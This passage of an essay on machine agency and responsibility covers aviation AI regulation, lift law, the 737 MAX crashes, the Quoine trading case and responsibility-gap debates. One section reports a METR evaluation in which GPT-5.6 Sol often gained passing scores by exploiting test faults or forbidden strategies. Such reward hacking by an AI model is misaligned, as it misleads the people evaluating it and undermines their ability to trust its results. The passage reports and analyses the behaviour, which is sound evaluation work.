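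The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed while in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can examine a learned system before it flies and examine each new version again. They cannot do this for a system that keeps changing, so they would have to show that the learning process is safe, which the FAA considers a matter for further research. The distinction matters less to Butlin, who counts a reinforcement learner as an agent even after its training has ended.

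The FAA expects its general regulations to work for learned systems, because they require only that equipment does its job and that its failures are acceptably safe, but it considers the existing software guidance inadequate. It wants companies to gain experience in low-risk uses, such as small drones, before moving to more dangerous ones.

The FAA also tells engineers to avoid personification and to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". Its first reason is that people who speak of an AI system as a colleague may become unclear about who is responsible for safety, which the FAA assigns to designers and other people, never to the system. Its second is that pilots may expect the system to fail as a human would, or think they can reason with it. According to the FAA, AI can do what an autopilot does but cannot be a copilot, although technology companies have made "copilot"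 a common name for AI assistants.

This advice is about language and doesn't settle whether an AI system is an agent. Someone could follow it and still accept Franklin and Graesser's view that a thermostat is one. But the Asiana crash supports the FAA's concern, because the pilots assumed the autothrottle would generally protect them from low speed. It did not provide that general protection, although a human colleague would have.

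European regulators have gone further towards detailed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

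Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal covers systems developed from data, including by supervised learning. It applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). In earlier guidance, EASA counted systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight as Level 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

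In a further draft of its technical guidance, EASA adds reinforcement learning and begins to consider Level 3, the most autonomous level in its scheme. EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities as human-centred and risk-based, with attention to training data and in-service monitoring. EASA's levels depend mainly on how people and the system share the work, so a regulator can use them without deciding whether the system has beliefs or goals.

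### Routes that nobody specified

A trained system may also do what its makers asked in a way that they did not foresee or had ruled out. In June 2026, such behaviour made it almost impossible for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, to measure how capable OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol was on software tasks.

METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people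 four hours in minutes.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
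|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the scoring can make so much difference. Suppose a model succeeds in nine out of ten one-hour tasks, five out of ten four-hour tasks and two out of ten 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours. Now suppose it got a passing score by cheating in four of its eight failures on the 16-hour tasks. If the testers count these as successes, it passes six out of ten, so its horizon is longer than 16 hours. The test has no tasks that long, so the testers have to guess the length at which its success rate would fall to half.

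METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. Other test results and the general trend also lead it to think that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, so the 270-hour figure is not good evidence of exceptional ability. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The result is better evidence about how learned systems reach their goals. The model repeatedly scored well in ways the test's designers did not intend. Chance does not explain this well, since the cheating was frequent and tended to produce the same useful result. METR also could not point to a rule in the model that produced the cheating, whereas the NTSB could point to one for HOLD. Unclear instructions may have caused some of the cheating, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

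Methods that nobody specified also matter more to agency than randomness does. Under Bennett's unity condition, a system is a better candidate for having wants if it does many different things that share little except their result. Solving a problem properly and exploiting a fault in the test are very different activities that both lead to a good score. "It is trying to get a good score" therefore predicts more of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour than "it is trying to solve the problem" does. An opponent could reply that training simply favoured whatever earned high scores, and that the model no more wants them than water wants to find a crack in a dam. Unlike water, however, the model changes its method when somebody rewords the task.

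The difference is between machines whose responses people wrote and machines that learned their responses in training, where people set only the standard of success. A lift could be in the second group, since a dispatcher rewarded for each boarding might learn to take passengers to the wrong floor, a way of earning rewards that nobody had specified. AI systems also differ from one another. An image classifier might be just as opaque as GPT-5.6 Sol without taking a series of steps towards anything. Some philosophers argue that when a machine that learned its responses does harm, nobody may be responsible for it.

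## Who answers for a lift or an autopilot

When a lift with hand-written rules injures someone, lawyers can usually start from a list of people who already had duties to its passengers. The same is true of autopilots, although two crashes showed how badly such a list can work.

### Lifts: who has which duty

Under the EU's lifts directive, the main duty falls on the *installer*, the firm that takes responsibility for the design, manufacture and installation of the lift and puts it on the market. The installer must make sure the lift meets the directive's safety requirements, test it and draw up the technical documents. The makers of safety components, such as door locks, have similar duties. HSENI's *Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU*, a guidance page from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains that component makers and installers must assess all the hazards of their products, such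 as how a door lock might fail, and then design and build them to suit that assessment.

The European Commission says the directive mainly concerns installers and component makers but also affects owners and users. National law governs most of what happens after a lift enters service. In Britain, for example, a competent person must examine a passenger lift in a workplace at least every six months.

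Florida's lift statute is unusually clear about when responsibility shifts to the owner. The firm with the construction permit must correct any faults until the state has inspected the lift and issued a certificate of operation. From then on, the owner is responsible for safe operation, maintenance and inspection, and may pass these duties to a tenant through the lease. The holder of the certificate must also report any accident to the state within five working days.

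Lift owners normally hire a maintenance firm, which can owe duties to passengers it has no contract with. In *Rogers v. Dorchester Associates* (1973), New York's highest court held that a firm that agrees to keep a lift in safe working order may be liable to a passenger for a defect it knew about or should have found.

Suppose a lift car leaves floor 7 with the landing door open, and somebody falls into the shaft. The obvious defendant is the lock's maker if the design was bad, or the installer if the lock was sound but wired wrongly. It is the maintenance firm if a routine visit should have revealed a worn contact, and the owner if nobody acted on a written warning. More than one of them may be liable, and the injured person may not know at first which of these happened.

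### The duty of a carrier

Most people owe others *reasonable care*, which is roughly what a sensible person would do in the circumstances. American law traditionally requires railways and other passenger carriers to meet a higher standard, the utmost care. In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), California's Supreme Court applied this higher duty to the owners of a lift in a shop. It reasoned that lift passengers, much like train passengers, face serious danger and can do nothing to help themselves if the machinery breaks.

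Other courts disagree. New York's highest court held in *Griffen v. Manice* (1901), a case about a death in an office lift, that an owner owes only reasonable care. The difference can matter when a precaution is expensive and the danger is slight. An owner who waits until next year to replace an ageing brake might meet the standard of reasonable care but not that of utmost care. Even under the higher standard, the owner does not have to pay for every accident, because the passenger must still show that somebody fell short of it.

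That can be difficult for a person who knows nothing about lifts and was inside one when it failed. Courts help by allowing a jury to infer negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine known as *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In its traditional form, the doctrine has three conditions:

1. Accidents of this kind do not ordinarily happen unless somebody has been negligent.
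2. The thing that caused the accident was under the defendant's control.
3. The injured person did not bring it about.

A made-up example shows why the inference can be reasonable. Suppose that one lift in 20 is badly maintained, and that a badly maintained lift is 100 times as likely as a well-maintained one to drop suddenly. The odds of bad maintenance are 1 to 19 before the accident and 100 to 19 after it, a probability of about 84 per cent. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely than not, so this would be enough. But it shows only that somebody was probably careless, which is why the doctrine also requires that the defendant controlled the lift.

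The federal appeal court case *Colmenares Vivas v. Sun Alliance Insurance* (1986) concerned an escalator, but the reasoning also applies to lifts. A couple were riding up an escalator at the main airport in Puerto Rico when the handrail stopped and the steps kept moving. The wife lost her balance. Her husband caught her but then fell down the stairs. They sued the airport authority's insurer, and the trial judge ruled against them because they had not shown any negligence.

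Two of the three appeal judges disagreed and ordered a new trial. They thought that handrails seldom stop in this way unless somebody has neglected them, and the couple had only been riding the escalator. Control was harder to establish, because the authority had hired Westinghouse to maintain the machine. The judges held that hiring a contractor did not relieve the authority of its duty to keep a public escalator safe, so the machine still counted as under its control.

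The third judge objected that an escalator is a complicated machine that may stop for many reasons, and that jurors cannot tell from ordinary experience which of those reasons involve negligence. The inference of negligence does depend on people knowing roughly why machines of a given kind fail, so it is easier to draw for a lift that falls than for a device too new to have a record of failures.

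### The pilot in command

Under section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the other operating rules as far as necessary. The regulation makes no exception for when the autopilot is engaged.

Other people are responsible for the machine itself. Before a manufacturer can sell a new kind of airliner, it must show the FAA that the design meets the safety standards and obtain a *type certificate*. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, and the owner or operator has to keep the aircraft in a safe condition. These duties overlap with the pilot's. If an aircraft climbs past the altitude selected on the autopilot because an engineer chose a bad control gain, the pilot is still supposed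 to notice and take over, but the manufacturer may have to pay for the damage.

*Brouse v. United States* (1949) is an early case about a pilot who had left the flying to an autopilot. According to the judgment, an army Black Widow fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles per hour "under robot control" one morning in July 1947 when it hit a small Aeronca Cub at the same height. The Cub's pilot, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18, both died. The army pilot did not know he had hit another plane until he got back to base.

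He said he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. At that speed, the fighter covered nearly a mile between looks. The judge found that the collision happened because nobody had kept a proper lookout, and that the fighter had also broken air traffic rules. He thought that people in charge of an aircraft under automatic control plainly had to keep a constant lookout, especially on an established airway. The families had sued the United States under a statute that allows claims for the negligence of federal employees, and the judge awarded them a total of $19,882.50, including $2,800 for the Cub.

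The judge enforced a duty that belonged to the people in charge of the fighter, although he described the plane itself as "totally oblivious" to the danger and "wholly unmindful of its duty". Nobody suggested that the autopilot had malfunctioned. It could not detect other aircraft, so somebody had to look out of the window, and the pilot could have done that.

### The 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners were in a much worse position. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. Fortune (2025) gives the combined death toll as 346. In both cases, a faulty sensor had triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

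Boeing had given the MAX bigger engines than older 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like the older 737s. MCAS was not part of the autopilot and worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It read the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots countered this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later.

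MCAS was a feedback loop, and it failed because its measurement was wrong. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Suppose MCAS acts when the measured angle is above 15 degrees, a threshold invented for this example. If the true angle is 5 degrees, the sensor reads 26 and MCAS lowers the nose. The true angle falls to 2 degrees, but the sensor still reads 23, so MCAS lowers the nose again. It would keep doing so as long as the reading stayed above 15, however steeply the aircraft was diving. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

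The Lion Air crew could not have known what they were fighting, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who already flew older 737s could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course and no time in a simulator. Boeing's safety analysis nevertheless relied on the assumption that a crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond within about four seconds, using an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB later criticised such assumptions because they left out the many other alarms that a single failed sensor could set off.

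After the first crash, Boeing drew attention to that procedure and to faults in the airline's maintenance. Some American politicians suggested that better-trained pilots would have saved the aircraft. The second crash made these explanations much harder to defend. The Ethiopian crew knew about the procedure and cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, as it required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel far enough to recover. The data suggest that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

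In October 2019, Indonesia's investigators still listed errors by the crew and maintenance staff, but they also listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the information missing from the manual. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight.

The criminal case had a less definite result. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving FAA officials about MCAS, and agreed to defer prosecution. The charge did not concern the deaths themselves. In 2022 a jury acquitted a former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors put on trial. The department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

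In May 2025 the two sides agreed that the department would drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Fortune reports that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The department argued that a trial verdict might spare Boeing any further punishment. O'Connor thought he had no authority to reject the deal and dismissed the case that November, although The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Families of the victims appealed, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026.

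Investigators could trace the crashes to a rule and to the company that wrote it, although no court convicted the company. The case was difficult because prosecutors had to prove what particular people knew and said, and then decide whether a trial was worth the risk, not because MCAS had made its own decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for something she had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

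One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The operators could not read the water level directly and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

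Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that people singled them out and paid too little attention to the control room's designers and to the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. She makes a similar argument about Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board.

The Lion Air crew fit Elish's description closely. In its safety analysis, Boeing treated the pilots as the backup for a system it had not told them about, so early accounts that concentrated on the pilots' performance blamed the people who knew least about it. The army pilot in *Brouse* fits the description poorly, because he knew what his autopilot could not do and could easily make up for it. The Asiana crew fall in between, because they misunderstood their autothrottle but could see their speed falling on the displays.

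Elish's idea could become an excuse for any operator, because everyone who works with automation has only partial control of it. It is more useful to ask what the operator knew, what she could have done and how long she had to do it. Section 91.3 makes the pilot responsible in advance, regardless of the answers. This gives her a strong reason to stay alert, but it doesn't establish who caused a particular crash.

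### Contracts made by trading programs

A trading program has no pilot or passengers, so there may be no obvious operator to blame when it does something absurd. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what such a program's owner "knew" about contracts the program had made by itself.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold automatically. In April 2017, B2C2's program sold about 309 units of the currency ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. The market price was around 0.04 bitcoin for each ether, so the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin. It happened like this:

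1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Quoine normally did about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making, the continual placing of orders to buy and sell so that others have somebody to trade with.
2. Six days later, hardly any orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically started buying ether for them at the best price available.
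3. B2C2's program usually worked out its own price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It now had too few, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, which its designer, Maxime Boonen, had entered in advance to make sure that it always had a number to work with.
4. The exchange matched the customers' orders with B2C2's.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, under which a contract may be void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. The customers had believed they would trade at roughly the market price. But no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they took place, so it was unclear whose knowledge should count.

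The trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared B2C2's trading program to a kitchen blender and said that such programs "have no mind of their own". With a blender, the relevant intention is that of the cook who switched it on. A trading program runs long after anyone has touched it, so the judge looked instead to the person who had made it work as it did, Boonen, and to what he intended when he wrote the relevant code.

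Four of the five appeal judges largely agreed, but they extended the period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a trader who discovered a fault in the market after writing her program could leave it running and profit from the fault. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. They found he had mostly wanted to keep the program running and protect the firm from unexpected events. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore in breach of contract, although the appeal judges overturned a separate finding that it had broken a trust.

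Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this gave B2C2 a windfall. Boonen emailed Quoine the morning after the trades under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown", so he had seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have thought that the trades resulted from a serious error. If so, he thought a court should be able to undo them, provided that no innocent third party would suffer.

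The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. That is a good reason to uphold a trade at a surprisingly bad price, but it is less persuasive for a price 250 times the market rate, which no customer had agreed to in any ordinary sense. Mance's test, however, would leave traders less certain which of their contracts would stand.

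Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer using artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The appeal judges pointed out that B2C2's program did just what Boonen had programmed it to do and could not develop responses of its own.

The argument depends mainly on a person having chosen how the program would respond, which is more than the program being deterministic. The Amsterdam lift dispatcher was deterministic once its training had ended, but nobody had chosen the numbers that determined its responses. If B2C2's fallback price had come out of training in the same way, it would have been pointless to ask why Boonen picked 10 bitcoin. A court could still ask what he had rewarded the program for, what he had seen it do in tests and whether he had kept it running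 after learning of a problem. Mance's test would need less adjustment, since it concerns how a reasonable trader would view the result and not how the program arrived at it.

### Duties that do not depend on agency

Quoine's lawyers had asked the trial judge to treat trading programs as the legal agents of the firms that used them. He declined to give a view on the legal relationship between computers and the people who control or program them, and decided the case without one. An inspector in Florida can also refuse to certify a lift without deciding whether it pursues goals. Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent, while Bennett denies that it wants anything, but all three could accept these decisions.

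The inspector does need a standard to compare the lift with. If its doors must stay locked while it moves, she can test them, and a court can later ask whether somebody should have tested them sooner. This works because engineers know fairly well how door locks fail, and because the owner knew before any accident that she was responsible for having the lift inspected. If any of these conditions is missing, a name on a certificate may not achieve much. Boeing had a legal duty to show the FAA that the MAX was safe, but FAA officials could not properly assess the risks of MCAS because they lacked important information about it.

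## Whether learned behaviour leaves nobody responsible

Nobody chooses a trained machine's responses the way Maxime Boonen chose his trading program's fallback price. Some philosophers conclude that such a machine could cause harm for which no person deserves blame, and they call this a *responsibility gap*.

### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over what happened (the *control condition*) and knew the relevant facts, or was in a position to know them (the *knowledge condition*). A passenger who hits the emergency stop because somebody shoved her fails the control condition, while a caretaker who restarts a lift because the mechanic wrongly told him it was safe fails the knowledge condition.

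In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) applies these conditions to machines. He thinks an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

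Sometimes neither is responsible. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is to blame and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. This vehicle does not learn, so harm without a culprit predates learning machines, but Matthias worries that they will make it much more common.

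### Matthias's argument

With one unstated step supplied, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could control and foresee it well enough.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can control or foresee what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So nobody can fairly blame the maker or the operator for what the machine does as a result of its learning.
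4. Nobody can fairly blame the machine either.
5. So some of the harm such machines do is harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He says little in defence of step 4, since he is writing about the people involved.

One of Matthias's main examples is a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias also points out that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the method and don't show that a programmer was careless.

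The table applies step 2 to this lift and to two others that leave the same executive waiting.

| | Lift with hand-written rules | Dispatcher frozen after training | Dispatcher that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the maker have foreseen the wait? | Yes, by working through the rules | Only by testing that situation or one like it | Not reliably, because the policy has changed since the tests |
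| Could the maker have prevented it? | Yes, by rewriting a rule | Yes, by retraining or adding a fixed rule, if tests had revealed the problem | Only by limiting in advance what the system could learn or do |
| Does step 2 hold? | No | Partly | Yes, for particular responses |

Step 2 is therefore the premise that changes, and its claim about knowledge changes before its claim about control. The maker of a frozen dispatcher has as much power over the product as the maker of an ordinary lift, but finds it much harder to work out what needs fixing.

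Matthias expected useful systems to keep learning during use, but many do not. The Amsterdam dispatcher had stopped learning by its final tests, and language models normally keep the same parameters while people use them. Developers cannot test an AI agent on everything its tools might return, but they can test the same model that customers will get. Much of today's AI therefore belongs in the middle column, where the argument is weaker.

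His claim that society cannot do without learning machines is also more plausible in some cases than in others. It may be true of some medical or scientific work, but it is not very convincing for lifts, since the Amsterdam dispatcher saved about two seconds per passenger in simulation. An owner who accepts an unpredictable system for a benefit of that size can be asked to defend that choice.

### Weapons that choose their targets

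Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons and does defend step 4. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and nothing malfunctioned. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime.

Sparrow rules out the candidates for blame in turn. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. If the machine really selects its own targets, Sparrow thinks that blaming the commanding officer means blaming her for a decision she did not control. She seems a better candidate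 than the programmers because an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible when shells land off target, but shells do not select their targets.

He argues that we could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering, so restricting its movements or dismantling it would not be enough. Its suffering would have to be real enough that, if it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

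Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, out of respect for the people killed, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He does not extend this to the cruise missiles and torpedoes of 2007, which he considers close enough to artillery. He sees a responsibility gap only where a machine's behaviour depends on something like beliefs, desires and values of its own, a much more demanding condition than Matthias's.

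Sparrow supports his argument by comparing such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but do not fully understand what they are doing. Their commanders do not fully control them, and punishing the children would not be appropriate. Sparrow thinks future weapons may also fall between tools and responsible agents.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers can also be used against him, because few people would blame a commander less because his soldiers were children. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled each child's decisions, because using them at all was a crime. Sparrow could correctly answer that this leaves open who is responsible for the particular killings, but that gap is considerably smaller than "nobody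 is responsible" suggests.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

The same thought is the most direct reply to Matthias's move from step 2 to step 3. Somebody who keeps a tiger in her garden cannot foresee or control what it will do on a given afternoon. That does not excuse her if it mauls a neighbour, because its unpredictability is why she should not have kept it there. She controlled whether the tiger was in the garden, and she knew the sort of thing tigers do.

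The maker of a lift dispatcher that learns in use may be able to predict how often it will cause long waits, though not who will have them. Suppose the system handles 2,000 calls a day and picks a lift at random for 1 per cent of them, to find out whether another choice would be better. That is 20 random choices a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one in a thousand of these leaves somebody waiting more than ten minutes, the maker can expect five such waits a year.

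Matthias thinks this kind of knowledge cannot help to decide who is responsible, because a statistic such as "97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best" does not guarantee that a given lift will not go wrong. But people often hold one another responsible on this basis. We hold someone responsible for dropping bricks from a roof into a busy street, even though she does not know whom she will hit. The statistic supports holding the maker responsible for imposing a risk. Whether the maker deserves blame depends on how large the risk was, what it was for and what the maker did to reduce it.

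In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It is separate from the question of who made the lift skip the 34th floor, but it may be most of what matters to the executive who wants to know whom to complain to.

Under the reply from deployment, there are still some harms for which no one is at fault. The maker may have tested the dispatcher thoroughly, published the risks and added a rule that no call may wait more than five minutes, and the owner may have had good reason to buy it. If harm follows anyway, the case resembles the vehicle on Mars, and it is hard to see why learning should make it more troubling than any other accident that happens despite reasonable care.

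### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that even a blameless person can owe an explanation for the harm they caused. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck that has nothing to do with him. Kiener says the driver is *answerable*, meaning that the child's parents may ask him to explain what he did and why, and he has a duty to reply. His answer may be as short as saying that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident.

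On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she didn't foresee it and did nothing wrong. The engineers who built a learning dispatcher would meet both conditions if it injured somebody, and so might the firm that tested it and the owner who ran it. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap.

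Other philosophers reject this account of answerability. Kiener reports that David Shoemaker, who thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, would say that the lorry driver is not answerable. Even if Kiener is right that somebody can be answerable to the victim when nobody is to blame, he has not shown that anybody deserves blame, which is what Matthias mainly denies.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that the gap exists. He opposes both the pessimists, who would restrict or ban AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who hope to bridge it, because both assume that technology has created one. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adjust to new kinds of machine. People probably will adjust, but their new ways of assigning responsibility may still be unfair, and Matthias's concern was fairness.

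Oimann and Tollon (2025) say in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this debate repeats older disagreements about what responsibility is, and they seem to be right. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving blame will find gaps that someone who thinks it is mainly about having to answer for what happened will not, even if they agree on every fact about the machine.

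It therefore helps to ask which kind of responsibility is missing. One way of dividing the problem distinguishes four gaps, illustrated here by a dispatcher in a council building that has neglected floor 12 for months:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the neglect. Better testing duties would narrow it, because somebody who skipped a required test would be at fault.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain their own part in it to the tenants. They would need records and a system they can understand.
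- In a *public accountability gap*, the council cannot explain the decisions to the public it serves. An outside audit would help with that.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, nobody sees it as their job to stop the neglect from happening again. The council could close this one by giving the job to someone, along with the power to do it.

Matthias was mostly concerned with culpability. A remedy for one gap may not help with another, since a council could explain everything fully and still find that no one was to blame.

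### Accepting responsibility in advance

People can also take on responsibility voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This challenges step 3 by finding a source of responsibility other than control. Similarly, somebody who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor didn't cause the default.

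Liability is easier to transfer than guilt, however. A general who has signed for a weapon may have to resign, apologise or go to prison when it bombs prisoners, but his signature does not make him a murderer. Sparrow would probably say that punishing the general as a murderer is the injustice he was worried about. The arrangement works better if the person who signs can also refuse to deploy the weapon, because signing then gives her a strong reason to find out what the weapon does.

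In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome when we face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or fails somebody. Suppose a hospital has one working lift and two patients on different floors who both need surgery at once. A porter who has to choose between them may be troubled by the decision for the rest of his life, even if he chose as well as anyone could. Letting a machine choose would spare him that distress.

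This has some appeal when the options really are equally bad. It doesn't help the executive on the 34th floor, since making him wait was a mistake and not a tragic choice. Organisations may also wrongly describe ordinary failures as tragic, as when a hospital has only one working lift because somebody decided how much to spend on maintenance.

### When many firms each control a part

Kiener's main example of a harm with several causes is a self-driving car crash. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally misclassifies a short gap in fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

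Several parties often contribute to what an AI agent does. Suppose a building manager uses an agent to book lift repairs, the agent hires an unqualified firm, and the lift later injures somebody. One company trained the language model, another built the program around it, a third runs the online directory that wrongly listed the firm as qualified, and the manager approved the booking. Each can truthfully say they did not know what the others' parts would do.

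Pointing to the decision to deploy the system is a weaker reply here. The manager made that decision but knows least about how the system works, while the model's developer knows a great deal about the model and nothing about the directory. There may be several small faults, such as an approval that took four seconds, but none serious enough to match the injury. Popa would still trace responsibility through the goals that people set. Discussing her mental health app, she includes both its designers and the medical professionals who judged it suitable for a particular patient. Tracing goals in this way identifies the right people to question, but does not settle how to divide the blame among them.

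Kiener's view holds up well, because he denies that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. Somebody who contributed very little may have a weaker duty to answer than somebody who contributed a lot, but she is still answerable. In practice, though, an injured passenger would have to approach four organisations, and each could give a sincere account that ends by mentioning the other three.

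Responsibility for learned behaviour holds up best when someone has accepted it in advance. One firm can promise to answer for the whole system, however many suppliers it has, so that a passenger has to deal with only that firm. The firm must be able to pay compensation and switch the system off. If it names an employee who can do neither, that employee becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

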